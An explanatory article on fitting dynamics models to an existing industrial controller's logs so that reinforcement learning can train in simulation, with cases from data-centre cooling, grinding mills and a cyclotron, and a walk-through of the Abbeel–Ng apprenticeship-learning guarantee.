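# Using an existing controller's data to learn a plant model for safer reinforcement learning in industry

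## What does it mean to learn a plant model from an expert controller?

Learning a plant model from an expert controller is a way to use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves decisions by trial and error, on equipment where errors are expensive. In control engineering, a plant is whatever a controller acts on, such as a boiler, a grinding mill or a cooling system. Nearly every plant already has an expert controller, which may be a feedback loop, a set of written rules or a crew of operators. Logs of its operation record what the plant did after each action, and engineers can use them to fit a model that predicts the plant's response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can then do its trial and error on the model, and only the finished controller has to run on the plant.

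### One server room

Server-room cooling is a useful example for introducing the terms. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu et al., 2025) describes work on two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China. One of them has 11 air-cooling units. Each unit has a fan that sets how much air it blows towards the servers and a valve that sets how much chilled water it uses to cool that air. The air enters a "cold aisle" in front of the racks, passes through the servers and leaves into a "hot aisle" behind them. By default, a PID controller (a simple feedback loop) runs each unit independently of the others.

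The *state* is the list of readings that describes the room at one moment. It includes temperatures and humidity in the aisles and air and water temperatures at each unit. It also includes the servers' power draw and the temperature of the arriving water, which the cooling system cannot influence. In rooms like these, the state has about 80 numbers. The *action* is the settings of everything the controller can adjust, here 11 fans and 11 valves, so it has 22 numbers. Five minutes later, the sensors give a new state. The state, action and next state form one *transition*, and the room's log held about 180,000 transitions, covering some 20 months of operation.

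A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state. The 11 PID loops taken together are a policy, and so is a neural network that reads all the sensors and sets all the fans. To compare policies one needs a score for each step, the *reward*. Zhan and colleagues used

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − Tmax)) − β₃ Σ v − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(L − Lmax)),

where f is a unit's fan speed, v its valve opening, L the temperature of the air leaving it, and T the reading of a cold-aisle sensor. The constant r₀ keeps the total positive and the β's are weights. The cube is there because a fan's power consumption grows with the cube of its speed, so that a fan at half speed needs an eighth of the power. The logarithmic terms work as soft alarms. With temperatures in degrees, a sensor five degrees below its limit adds a penalty of about 0.007 before weighting, a sensor at the limit adds 0.69, and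 one five degrees above it adds about 5.

The requirement that the cold aisle stay below 25°C is a *constraint*. A penalty in the reward discourages overheating but doesn't forbid it, so if its weight is badly chosen, a policy could overheat the aisle to save energy. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, give a stricter form, which requires the state to stay inside its permitted set at every step with at least a chosen probability. They consider it insufficient for most engineering systems that a policy respect its limits only on average.

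The *dynamics model* is a learned function M that predicts the next state from the present state and action, s′ ≈ M(s, a). It may return a single prediction or a distribution over possible next states. In a toy example from Bloor and colleagues, a process at medium temperature under high coolant flow drops to a low temperature nine times in ten and otherwise stays at medium. Repeatedly feeding the model its own prediction and the policy's next action produces a *rollout*, a simulated run of the server room that doesn't affect the real servers.

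### The controllers already in place

A PID controller takes the error e between a reading and its target, the setpoint, and computes Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt. The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Tuning the controller means choosing the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd. In a survey of more than 11,000 controllers, 97% of the regulatory loops used PID. *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) traces that figure to a US survey of 2002, and *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (Pachner, Otta and colleagues, 2026) still cites it. The 2026 paper adds that engineers tune most loops by stepping the setpoint, looking at the response and adjusting a gain by judgement. In 2018, the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control polled its members, and 91% rated PID's impact on industry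 as high (IFAC, 2019). The poll reflects the impressions of a committee of about 80 people, not a count of equipment.

In the same poll, 62% rated model-predictive control (MPC) highly. An MPC controller searches for the sequence of actions that scores best in a model of the plant, applies the first action, and then searches again from the new state. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that MPC has been standard in various industries since the 1980s, and that large economic gains usually require a layer of advanced control that optimises the setpoints of the PID loops. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) points out that most industrial MPC installations keep PID loops underneath for moment-to-moment regulation.

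An expert system can occupy the same upper layer. It uses an inference engine to apply a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules supplied by experienced people. In a plain rule-based system, the condition "pressure is high" is either true or false. A fuzzy system lets it be partly true, since human experts often decide without precise quantities (*A systematic review on expert systems for improving energy efficiency*, 2024). *Digital twin with automatic disturbance detection for an expert-controlled SAG mill* (Quintanilla, Mancilla et al., 2025) describes one used on a semi-autogenous grinding mill, a rotating drum that breaks up large rocks. The system reads the level and rate of change of quantities such as bearing pressure and motor power, classifies how critical the situation is, and proposes new setpoints for the feed tonnage, the percentage of solids and the mill speed. Lower-level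 loops then carry these out. The system cuts tonnage only as a last resort, because doing so relieves the mill but directly reduces output.

Human operators sit above and between all of these. They choose many of the setpoints and take over by hand when something looks wrong.

These controllers are all cautious, and much of that caution is rational. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives the example of hot water that must be at 60°C or more. Because disturbances make the temperature vary, the setpoint has to be higher, say 65°C, and the plant pays for the extra heat. The economic optimum is almost always right beside a constraint, and plants keep some distance from it because their control is imperfect. A plant therefore has to reduce the variation before it can move its setpoint closer to the limit.

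Some of the caution has less to do with physics. Where no online measure of performance exists, operators tend to pick the setpoint that spares them disruption and stress, according to ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation. Hand-tuned local loops waste energy in another way. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google server floor where each cooling unit had its own PID controller, and the units could settle into a pattern in which some did little while others ran at full capacity to compensate. This wastes power because, by the cube law, two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed while using a quarter of the power. Google had added supervisory software to rebalance the units by rules of thumb.

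Better control could recover at least part of this slack, which is the commercial reason for trying reinforcement learning. But because the same caution keeps the plant within a narrow operating range, the logs contain little data on how the plant behaves outside that range.

### Reinforcement learning, on and off the plant

A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts a policy to increase the total reward from its actions, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Zhan and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At five-minute steps, a reward just under six hours away counts half as much as an immediate one, so heat that builds up slowly can still influence the policy. The algorithm needs data on the results of different actions, including actions that turn out badly, and in its textbook form it gets this data by trying them.

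Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in what they learn from experience. A *model-free* method does not model the plant's dynamics. It may learn a value function Q(s, a), the expected total discounted reward after taking action a in state s, and then prefer actions with high values, or it may adjust the policy directly. A *model-based* method learns or is given a dynamics model and uses it to predict the effects of actions before they are taken. An MPC controller can use the model to replan at every step, or a policy can be trained on rollouts simulated with the model.

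They also differ in where the experience comes from. In *online* learning the algorithm acts on the plant while it trains, whereas in *offline* learning it has only a fixed set of logged data. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, argue that the first phase of training needs a model of the process, because a policy that starts out random would need a prohibitive amount of data to learn directly on an industrial plant. The server room's slow sampling supports their argument. Zhan and colleagues note that common benchmarks for offline learning often supply a million samples for simple tasks. At one sample every five minutes, the server room would take nine and a half years to produce that many.

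The two distinctions are independent. Lazic and colleagues used a model-based method but collected new data for it, by varying the fans and valves of a working server floor within safe bounds for a few hours. *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2018) describes a method from Siemens that is both model-based and offline. The method first trains a model on existing plant data, then scores each candidate policy by rollouts in that model. The candidates are sets of fuzzy rules, so that an engineer can read the chosen policy. The tests ran only on a simulated industrial benchmark.

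### Four uses of the same logs

An algorithm can learn quite different things from an archive of transitions, and the literature does not always distinguish them. *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers the main options for process plants, where records of closed-loop operation are abundant.

The simplest approach is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to output the action the expert controller took in each logged state. In the server room, it would produce a neural network that imitates 11 PID loops, including their caution. This network would be of little use as an end product, but both Lin and colleagues and Pan and colleagues recommend behaviour cloning as a starting point for further training, since the policy then starts by imitating the existing controller instead of acting at random.

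*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. The hope is that this will carry over to new conditions better than copying the expert's actions. Bloor and colleagues cite a case in which researchers recovered the operating policy of a crystallisation process from the behaviour of an expert MPC controller. MPC controllers are more promising subjects than PID loops because they optimise an explicit objective. On Google's server floor, the PID loops held the temperature of the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above that of the incoming water. An algorithm could well infer from this behaviour that the goal was to maintain the offset, when the operator actually wants cool servers and a low energy bill.

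*Model-free offline learning* takes the reward as given and estimates the values Q(s, a) from the log. Unlike cloning, it can improve on the expert by combining the better decisions from different parts of the data. It tends to overestimate the value of actions that the log does not contain, so most methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

The remaining use is to learn how the plant responds, which is what learning a plant model means. Quintanilla and colleagues did this by training a small neural network on 68 hours of the mill's operation under the fuzzy expert system. The network predicted bearing pressure and motor power two and a half minutes ahead with errors below 5%. They wanted to adjust the limits within which the expert system works and did not train a reinforcement-learning policy, but such training would need a model of this kind. A dynamics model also has an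 advantage over a table of values when the goal changes. If the operator of a server room lowers the temperature limit from 25°C to 22°C, every value learned under the old reward is out of date, but the dynamics model can still be used because air and water behave as before.

Real projects mix these uses. Zhan and colleagues learned a dynamics model of their server rooms but never ran rollouts in it to train the policy. Instead, they used the model's internal representation of states and actions as the input to a value function, which they learned offline, and added a term that kept the policy close to the logged actions. Their results on the working data centre are therefore good evidence that a learned model of the physics helps offline learning, but only indirect evidence about training policies inside a model.

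Learning a plant model differs from the other uses of an expert's data because the expert does not have to act well. Behaviour cloning trains the algorithm to reproduce the expert's actions, including the bad ones. A dynamics model instead takes the state and action as inputs and predicts the next state. If an operator opens a valve at the wrong moment, the temperatures that follow are still a correct record of what the valve does. The data must have *excitation*, meaning variation in the actions that the state does not dictate, and *coverage*, meaning a wide enough range of states and actions. A skilled expert may provide neither. For example, if an excellent operator never has cause to touch a valve, the logs contain no data on what that valve does. Lazic and colleagues got a better model from three hours of random, bounded changes to the fans and valves than from a week of logs under the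 PID controllers, although the week held 56 times as much data.

The value of an expert controller's logs on any given plant depends on three open questions. The first is how much danger is removed by moving the trial and error into a model, given that the finished policy must still act on real fans and valves. The second is how the plant would behave in conditions that are missing from the logs because a cautious controller always avoided them. The third is whether a mediocre expert makes the new policy mediocre too, or weakens it only where the expert's habits made the data poor.

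## How are a controller's logs turned into a dynamics model?

Engineers have to convert a plant's archive into a set of transitions before they can fit a dynamics model. The archive holds separate sensor records, often taken at different rates and interrupted by shutdowns, and it does not label which signals are actions and which are responses. The choices engineers make in resolving these problems limit what the model can later do. Quintanilla and colleagues' work on modelling a grinding mill illustrates the process, from raw records to automatic retraining.

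### Choosing the signals and aligning the records

The signals fall into three groups: actions, measured responses, and disturbances, which affect the plant but cannot be set by the controller. On the mill, the actions are feed tonnage, percentage of solids and mill speed, and the responses are bearing pressure and motor power. Ore hardness and wear of the drum's metal liner are important disturbances, but neither is an input to the model, so it learns the mill's response for whatever ore and liner the mill had on the logged days.

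When sensors do record a disturbance, it should be one of the model's inputs. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) models a proton-accelerating cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The model has 14 inputs that a controller can adjust, mostly magnet-coil currents, and seven that it can only observe, such as temperatures. A rollout needs a value for each of these disturbances at every future step, which can come from the log or from a separate forecast.

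The modeller must also decide whether the action is the setpoints that the expert system chooses or the tonnage, solids and speed that the lower-level loops actually reach. Quintanilla and colleagues found that the actual values did not always keep up with the setpoints, so they fitted two models. One predicts the actual values from the setpoints, and the other predicts the mill's pressure and power from the actual values. Using the mill model alone would have meant assuming that every setpoint change took effect at once.

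The raw data were six months of readings at five-second intervals. Filtering kept only periods when the mill was running, the feed and solids were above their minimum levels, and the expert system was online. Taking the median of every six neighbouring readings removed isolated spikes and left one value per 30 seconds. The largest remaining data set, with 8,156 time steps (68 hours), became the training data. The next largest, with 1,013 steps (about eight hours), became the validation data.

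The 68 hours are less than 2% of the six months. The filter makes the data consistent, but it also removes start-ups and any hours when operators ran the mill by hand, which probably contained some of the most varied actions in the archive.

The channels in the cyclotron's archive had different sampling rates, so Haj Tahar and colleagues resampled them all to one value every 200 milliseconds. This gave about 27 million samples from some 63 days of operation.

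### Using past values where sensors are missing

A transition is only useful for prediction if the state contains everything that affects what happens next, and few plants have enough sensors for that. In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints*, Leiva, Canales and colleagues (2026) worked on rock breakers, the remotely operated hydraulic arms that mines use to break up oversized rocks. They measured only the angles of the arm's joints, not the speeds or the hydraulic pressures. A single set of angles doesn't show whether the arm is moving, so they gave the model a short history of angles and commands, which does.

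The simplest model with a memory of this kind is linear. Control engineers call it ARX, for "autoregressive with exogenous inputs":

yₜ₊₁ = A₁yₜ + … + Aₘyₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + B₁uₜ + … + Bₙuₜ₋ₙ₊₁ + D dₜ + c.

Here y is the measured responses, u the actions and d the measured disturbances. The A's describe how the plant would continue from its recent past, and the B's describe the actions' effects. A policy can improve on the expert controller only if the B's are right.

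Replacing the weighted sum with a nonlinear function g, usually a neural network, gives a NARX model:

yₜ₊₁ = g(yₜ, …, yₜ₋ₘ₊₁, uₜ, …, uₜ₋ₙ₊₁).

Quintanilla and colleagues used this form for the mill. Their network has a single hidden layer with two neurons and uses data from the previous 12 time steps (six minutes). They tried different numbers of neurons and past steps, and chose the smallest combination that was not clearly worse than larger ones.

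A recurrent network doesn't need a fixed list of past values. It carries a memory h from step to step:

hₜ = φ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b), ŷₜ₊₁ = V hₜ + c,

where xₜ contains the current responses, actions and disturbances, and φ is a curve such as tanh that keeps the memory within bounds. In practice, engineers often choose a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It adds learned "gates", factors between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add, and these help it to retain information over many steps.

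### From one step to a rollout

The usual way to fit any of these models is to minimise the average squared error of its one-step predictions,

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − M_θ(sₜ, aₜ)‖²,

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and sₜ includes any past values. Engineers normally rescale the signals first, so that a quantity with large numerical values doesn't dominate the sum. A linear model has an exact solution, whereas a neural network needs gradual adjustment by gradient descent.

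During this fitting, each prediction starts from measured values. In a rollout, only the first one does, and every later prediction builds on the errors before it. If the one-step error is at most ε, and each step multiplies an existing error by at most L, the error after H steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this form. With L = 1.1, the bound is about 6 times ε after 5 steps and almost 1,200 times ε after 50. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 times ε.

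How quickly a learned model's prediction errors compound depends heavily on the plant's stability. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on simulated systems of varying stability. The error soon levelled off on stable systems but grew quickly on systems close to instability. Many industrial processes settle by themselves after a disturbance, so long rollouts are more reliable for them than general warnings about compounding error suggest. However, the error may still level off at a value too large for control.

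A good one-step score is weak evidence that a model's rollouts will be accurate. Schoukens and Ljung (2019) point out in *Nonlinear System Identification* that when sampling is fast enough, even a very simple linear model often predicts the next reading well, and that a model which predicts well can fail completely as a simulator. *Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020) gives an example with a nonlinear oscillator. A NARX model's mean squared error was 0.000058 when it received the measured past at every step, and about 17 times higher, at 0.001, when it ran on its own predictions.

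One remedy is to train on rollouts as well as testing on them. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, let the model run for h steps and minimise

L_α = Σⱼ αⱼ ‖sₜ₊ⱼ − ŝₜ₊ⱼ‖², summed over j = 1 to h,

where ŝₜ₊ⱼ is the prediction j steps into the rollout and the weights αⱼ add up to 1. The method helped most when the sensor readings were noisy, as they are on most plants. With clean readings and a deterministic system, ordinary one-step training was hard to beat. The "simulation error method", which *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* (2020) uses as a comparison, goes further and minimises the error of a free-running simulation.

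Quintanilla and colleagues fitted the mill's network to one-step errors and then tested it on rollouts of five steps, or two and a half minutes. For these they connected three modules in a loop:

1. A fuzzy-logic module proposes new setpoints.
2. A linear model of the lower-level loops converts the setpoints into actual tonnage, solids and speed.
3. The NARX network predicts the resulting bearing pressure and motor power, which go back to the first module.

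After the two and a half minutes, 99% of errors should lie within ±1% for pressure and ±5% for power. The spread widened with each step because the network's errors fed back into its inputs.

The fuzzy rules in the first module simulate the expert system and are not the control software that runs the mill. Quintanilla and colleagues did not learn a new policy, and they left the planned adjustment of the expert system's limits for future work.

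Two and a half minutes would be short for training a policy. With the server room's discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, or about 35 minutes on the mill. The test also used the simulated expert system as the controller throughout, so it provides no evidence of how well the model would predict under a different controller.

### Noticing when the plant has changed

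Liners wear down, ore changes and crews replace parts, so an accurate model may become wrong within months. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) lists the plant-specific work of keeping a model valid as a drawback of model-based control and as one reason to prefer a model-free method.

Quintanilla and colleagues automated some of this work. At every time step, their system compares the latest 30 prediction errors, which cover 15 minutes, with the errors from training. Statistical tests check whether the mean, variance, distribution or correlation of the errors has changed. A counter goes up by one if any test detects a change and returns to zero otherwise. The system retrains the network when the counter passes 103 for bearing pressure or 181 for motor power, which takes about 52 or 90 minutes of uninterrupted abnormal errors, respectively.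 Quintanilla and colleagues chose these thresholds by running the detector on the validation data and raising each one until the detector gave no alarms.

They then tested the detector by altering the data to imitate a worn liner or harder ore. One month of liner wear, which they took to be 2%, caused no alarm. Five months of wear triggered retraining of the pressure model three times, and a 10% increase in ore hardness triggered it after 7,000 seconds, or nearly two hours. The power model never triggered retraining, although the simulated harder ore raised motor power too.

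A two-hour delay may be acceptable when the model only provides recommendations to an expert system that has its own limits. It is more worrying if a learned policy depends on the model to choose its actions. Retraining also uses only recent data, possibly little more than the steps that triggered the alarm. A network fitted to an hour or two of steady operation could match the present ore well but lose what it had learned about other conditions.

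### A policy trained in a model of a grinding circuit

In *LSTM-Reinforcement Learning Hybrid Approach for P80 Forecasting and Control in Grinding Circuits* (World Mining Congress, Lima, 2026), Gomez Paredes and Gomez Sucasaca fitted a recurrent model to the operating history of an industrial grinding circuit and trained a policy in that model, a step that Quintanilla and colleagues did not take.

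The target was the P80, the sieve size through which 80% of the ground ore passes. If it drifts, the later stages recover less metal. The raw data had one reading per second. Values outside operating limits confirmed by experienced metallurgists were removed, and the rest were averaged over five minutes. The first 70% of the record was used for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. Keeping the data in time order avoids testing a model on moments that fall between its training examples.

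The model is an LSTM that takes the last 30 minutes of data and predicts the P80 five and ten minutes ahead. Gomez Paredes and Gomez Sucasaca compared a version that used only operating variables with one that also received past values of the P80:

| Inputs and horizon | Variance explained (R²) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Operating variables only, 5 minutes | 0.62 | 6.25 µm |
| With past P80, 5 minutes | 0.94 | 2.08 µm |
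| With past P80, 10 minutes | 0.90 | 2.88 µm |

They chose the version with past P80 as the training environment. To train the policy, they ran ten-step rollouts in the LSTM and used its gradients to work out how each action should change to increase the reward. Over 300 rounds of training, the average return rose from −32.8 to +1.9. In the simulation, the policy brought the P80 from about 183 µm to within 10 µm of the 160 µm target.

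All of these control results come from the LSTM used to train the policy. Gomez Paredes and Gomez Sucasaca did not test the policy on the plant, and they describe their work as a first-stage result, although they write in the abstract that deploying the system "ensures P80 stability". The results show that the method runs and that the policy learned to do well in the model, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would do equally well in the mill.

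The accuracy figures cover predictions up to ten minutes ahead, but the policy trained on rollouts of ten five-minute steps, or 50 minutes. The published errors therefore give little information about the model's accuracy over the last 40 minutes of each rollout.

Adding past P80 values to the inputs cut the average error by two-thirds, mostly because the P80 changes slowly and its last value is a good guide to its next one. That is useful for a forecast, but training a policy requires a model that predicts how the P80 responds when the feed rate changes. *On the Simulation of Polynomial NARMAX Models* (2018) explains that including past outputs among the inputs can make a relatively simple model look better than it is, and that a simulation without them usually exposes its faults more clearly. A forecast that repeated the last P80 might also score well at five minutes, but it would be useless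 for choosing actions. The training also had no mechanism to keep the policy away from actions that are rare in the data.

Some other projects have had good results on real machines. Leiva and colleagues trained their model on about 68 minutes of data from human operators and evaluated it on another eight minutes. They then trained a policy in the model and ran it on a real mini-excavator arm without further adjustment. The policy placed the hammer within 12 cm of its targets. The arm is an easier case in one respect. Its operators have to move it from place to place, so their data are likely to include varied actions, while an expert system that holds a mill steady has no such reason to vary its actions.

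Haj Tahar and colleagues were more cautious, even though their cyclotron model explained 99% of the variance in held-out data. They used it only to pretrain the policy, then continued training for several hours on the real machine, at a beam current low enough to limit the damage from mistakes.

### Why a low error can hide a wrong model

A held-out section of the log has the same weakness as the training data, because the same controller chose the actions in both. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, show how badly this can mislead. In their example, a ball's height y changes by the amount of the action a, apart from some noise:

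yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + aₜ.

A controller keeps the ball near a height of 62.5 by choosing, with slight variation, aₜ = (62.5 − yₜ)/15. Rearranging this gives yₜ = 62.5 − 15aₜ, and substituting that into the first equation gives

yₜ₊₁ = 62.5 − 14aₜ.

Both equations for yₜ₊₁ fit the log almost equally well, but increasing the action by 1 raises the ball by 1 in the true equation and lowers it by 14 in the other. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on the log, it predicted that larger actions would push the ball down. Its error was small on data from the original controller and grew when the controller had a different target height. The network's inputs included the current height, so the mistake did not come from a missing sensor.

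The same thing could happen on a mill. The expert system cuts the ore feed when bearing pressure is high, so low feed and high pressure tend to occur together in the log. A model trained on the log might treat low feed as a cause of high pressure and still predict accurately as long as the expert system controls the mill. A policy trained in that model would learn to respond to high pressure by increasing the feed.

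The held-out error is the model's average error over the states and actions that the old controller produced. The average error over the states and actions that a new policy will produce limits the gap between that policy's predicted and real performance, but the log may contain few such states and actions. Schoukens and Ljung therefore advise engineers to validate a model on data that cover its intended use, and to avoid extrapolation unless physical knowledge supports it.

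Chen and colleagues address this by giving extra weight during training to the transitions that an adversarial policy, one designed to find the model's mistakes, would be most likely to visit. On the ball problem, the resulting model's response to the action was nearly right. Its error on the original log was slightly higher than the ordinary network's, so an engineer who chose between the two by that error would have picked the wrong one.

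Deliberately varying the actions is another way to separate their effects from the controller's usual behaviour. Yan, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control*, using an injection-moulding machine, which presses molten plastic into a mould. For each of two products, they recorded the pressure curve in the mould at all 27 combinations of three holding pressures, three injection speeds and three mould temperatures. Their model infers which change in settings would explain a change in the curve. When they trained it on eight combinations, the direction of the inferred change was off by an average of 12 degrees for one product and 18 for the other. With only four combinations, which varied one setting at a time, the error was 35 degrees.

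Yan and colleagues still did not let the model control the machine. A dirty sensor can change the curve in the same way as a higher holding pressure, and the right response is then to clean the sensor without changing the pressure.

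## Why is this safer than trial and error on the plant?

Trial and error on a plant is most dangerous at the start, when the algorithm has learned the least. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks* (Braniff and Tian, 2026) names concerns about safety and interpretability, particularly during early exploration, as the main barriers to reinforcement learning in chemical process control. An expert controller's logs can replace some of that exploration with data recorded while the plant was under control. The main theoretical support is a 2005 theorem that bounds how often a learner can fail if it starts from a teacher's data, but not how much damage a single failure does.

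### What exploration demands

E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), an algorithm that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, builds a model of the system as it runs. While parts of the model are inaccurate, the algorithm runs "exploration policies", which steer the system towards the state-action pairs that the model predicts badly. Once the model is good enough, it switches to an "exploitation policy", which maximises reward according to the model. Later variants merge the two phases by assigning a high reward to anything unknown, so that maximising reward also leads the policy to explore. This exploration lets the algorithms reach near-optimal performance in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

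On a plant, the poorly known states are mostly the ones that operators have carefully avoided. Abbeel and Ng (2005) warned in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that E3, an algorithm that deliberately explores such states, would crash an autonomous helicopter and might well cause an explosion in a chemical plant. The first crash in their own helicopter project happened when a human pilot explored the limits of flight by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

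Full exploration would also take too long. The server room in the first section has 22 fan and valve settings. With only two positions for each, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and trying each once for five minutes would take 40 years. Most current algorithms explore less thoroughly than E3, often by adding random variation to the policy's actions. They still learn that a state is bad by getting into it, even though they don't seek out unknown states.

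### What a demonstration is good for

In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal (1997) compared several ways to use data from a teacher's five successful trials on a simulated pendulum. The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the controller had to swing it back and forth to get it upright.

With a pretrained policy, the learner could swing the pendulum up at once, but it then needed as long as a learner without any demonstration to find out how to balance it. Pretraining the dynamics model made no difference when the learner practised only on the real (here simulated) pendulum. When the learner also practised in the pretrained model, with five trials there after each real one, it needed only two or three real trials to swing the pendulum up and keep it there.

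Schaal also had a robot arm balance a pole. Without a demonstration, the robot took 10 to 20 trials to balance the pole reliably for more than a minute. After watching a person do it for 30 seconds, it needed only one trial. The dynamics model was the most reliable thing to learn from the demonstration. People balance a pole partly using internal states that a camera can't record, so a policy copied from them could easily be unstable. Plant operators also act on information that isn't recorded in the archive, such as an unusual noise, which is a reason to learn how the plant responds rather than copy the operator.

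These were small laboratory tasks. On an easier, nearly linear balancing problem in simulation, every method benefited from the demonstration. Still, the number of real trials is a fair first measure of risk, because a trial in a model can't break anything.

### Learning from a teacher without exploring

Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. The teacher can be any existing policy, and they do not assume that it is a good one. The algorithm has five steps:

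1. Let the teacher perform the task a number of times. Record the states and actions, and average the total reward.
2. Fit a dynamics model to all the data recorded so far.
3. Find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, in the model.
4. Run this policy on the real system several times, recording the data and averaging the reward.
5. If the average is about as good as the teacher's, stop. Otherwise add the new data to the old and return to step 2.

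Every policy the algorithm runs on the real system is the best one its current model allows, so it never tries an action just to see what happens. Abbeel and Ng point out that control engineers already work in a similar way. They build a simulator from data, design a controller in it, and, if the controller fails in reality, adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure. Abbeel and Ng also argue that a client who pays for each experiment will more readily accept a best attempt at the task than experiments run only to gather data.

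### How errors in the model become errors in value

The proof depends on a result known as the Simulation Lemma, which connects the accuracy of a model to the accuracy of its verdict on a policy. Let U(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over a run of H steps, with each reward between 0 and Rmax. Suppose that there is a set of well-modelled state-action pairs with two properties:

- For every pair in the set, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one.
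- When π runs on the real system, it stays inside the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − η.

Then the policy's value in the model differs from its real value by at most

|U_real(π) − U_model(π)| ≤ H²εRmax + ηHRmax.

The distance ε is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If a process drops to a low temperature 90% of the time and the model predicts 89%, then ε is 0.01.

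The first term multiplies the chance that the model and the real system diverge by the reward error this could cause. The chance is at most ε at each step, so at most Hε over the run. The error could be as large as the run's whole reward, which is up to HRmax. The second term covers runs that leave the well-modelled set, where the whole reward could also be wrong.

In a run of 100 steps with a maximum reward of 1 per step, the total lies between 0 and about 100. If η is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the bound is 10 + 1 = 11, so a policy that scores 90 in the model is worth at least 79 in reality. If ε is 0.01 and η stays the same, the bound is 100 + 1 = 101, which is more than the whole range of possible scores. A model that is wrong about one percent of the probability at each step therefore gives no guarantee over 100 steps, which would be only a little over eight hours in the server room.

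Abbeel and Ng show that if the next state is continuous and has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, an error of d in the predicted mean gives an ε of at most d/(σ√(2π)). If the state is a temperature and σ is half a degree, keeping ε to 0.001 by this formula means predicting the mean to within about a thousandth of a degree.

The lemma describes the worst case, in which a small error is never corrected and does as much harm as possible. Models of plants that settle by themselves usually do much better. The more serious difficulty is η, which is small for the expert controller's policy but close to 1 for a new policy that soon leaves the logged region. The second term alone then rises to 100, even if the model is accurate inside that region.

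### Why the failures come to an end

Abbeel and Ng proved that, with enough demonstrations and test runs, their algorithm very probably stops after a limited number of rounds with a policy nearly as good as the teacher's. "Limited" means polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof covers systems with a finite number of states and systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Aφ(xₜ) + Buₜ + noise,

where φ is a known function of the state and A and B are unknown matrices.

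The argument combines two facts. First, after enough demonstrations, the model gives a correct estimate of the value of the teacher's policy, and it continues to do so as data from other policies come in. Second, the system can visit badly modelled state-action pairs only a limited number of times, because each visit yields data that improve the model there.

Suppose a new policy does clearly worse than the teacher on the real system. The new policy was the best one in the model, so its estimated value was at least as high as the teacher's. The model's estimate for the teacher was accurate, so its estimate for the new policy must have been too high. By the Simulation Lemma, this can happen only if the new policy has a substantial chance of reaching badly modelled state-action pairs on the real system. Its test runs can then record what happens there, which will make the next model better.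 The model has a limited number of errors to correct, so the failures must eventually stop.

With a finite number of states, new data don't spoil the model of the teacher's behaviour, because each state-action pair has its own statistics. But in the linear case, the same matrices apply everywhere, so data from one strange run could distort predictions for normal operation. Abbeel and Ng show that this is very unlikely. On the teacher's data, the true matrices fit better than any seriously wrong ones, by a margin that grows with the number of demonstrations. The probability that later data cancel this margin shrinks exponentially, even if an adversary chooses where to collect them.

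This reasoning holds only if the plant has exactly the assumed form. Real mills and boilers don't, and the reasoning doesn't cover a neural network that engineers refit after every failure. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) relaxes the requirement. Its method does nearly as well as any policy whose states and actions resemble those in the exploration data, provided that some available model fits the data well. That data can come from an expert or an existing policy, possibly with random variation in the actions. For a plant, the guarantee is therefore strongest for modest improvements on the expert controller.

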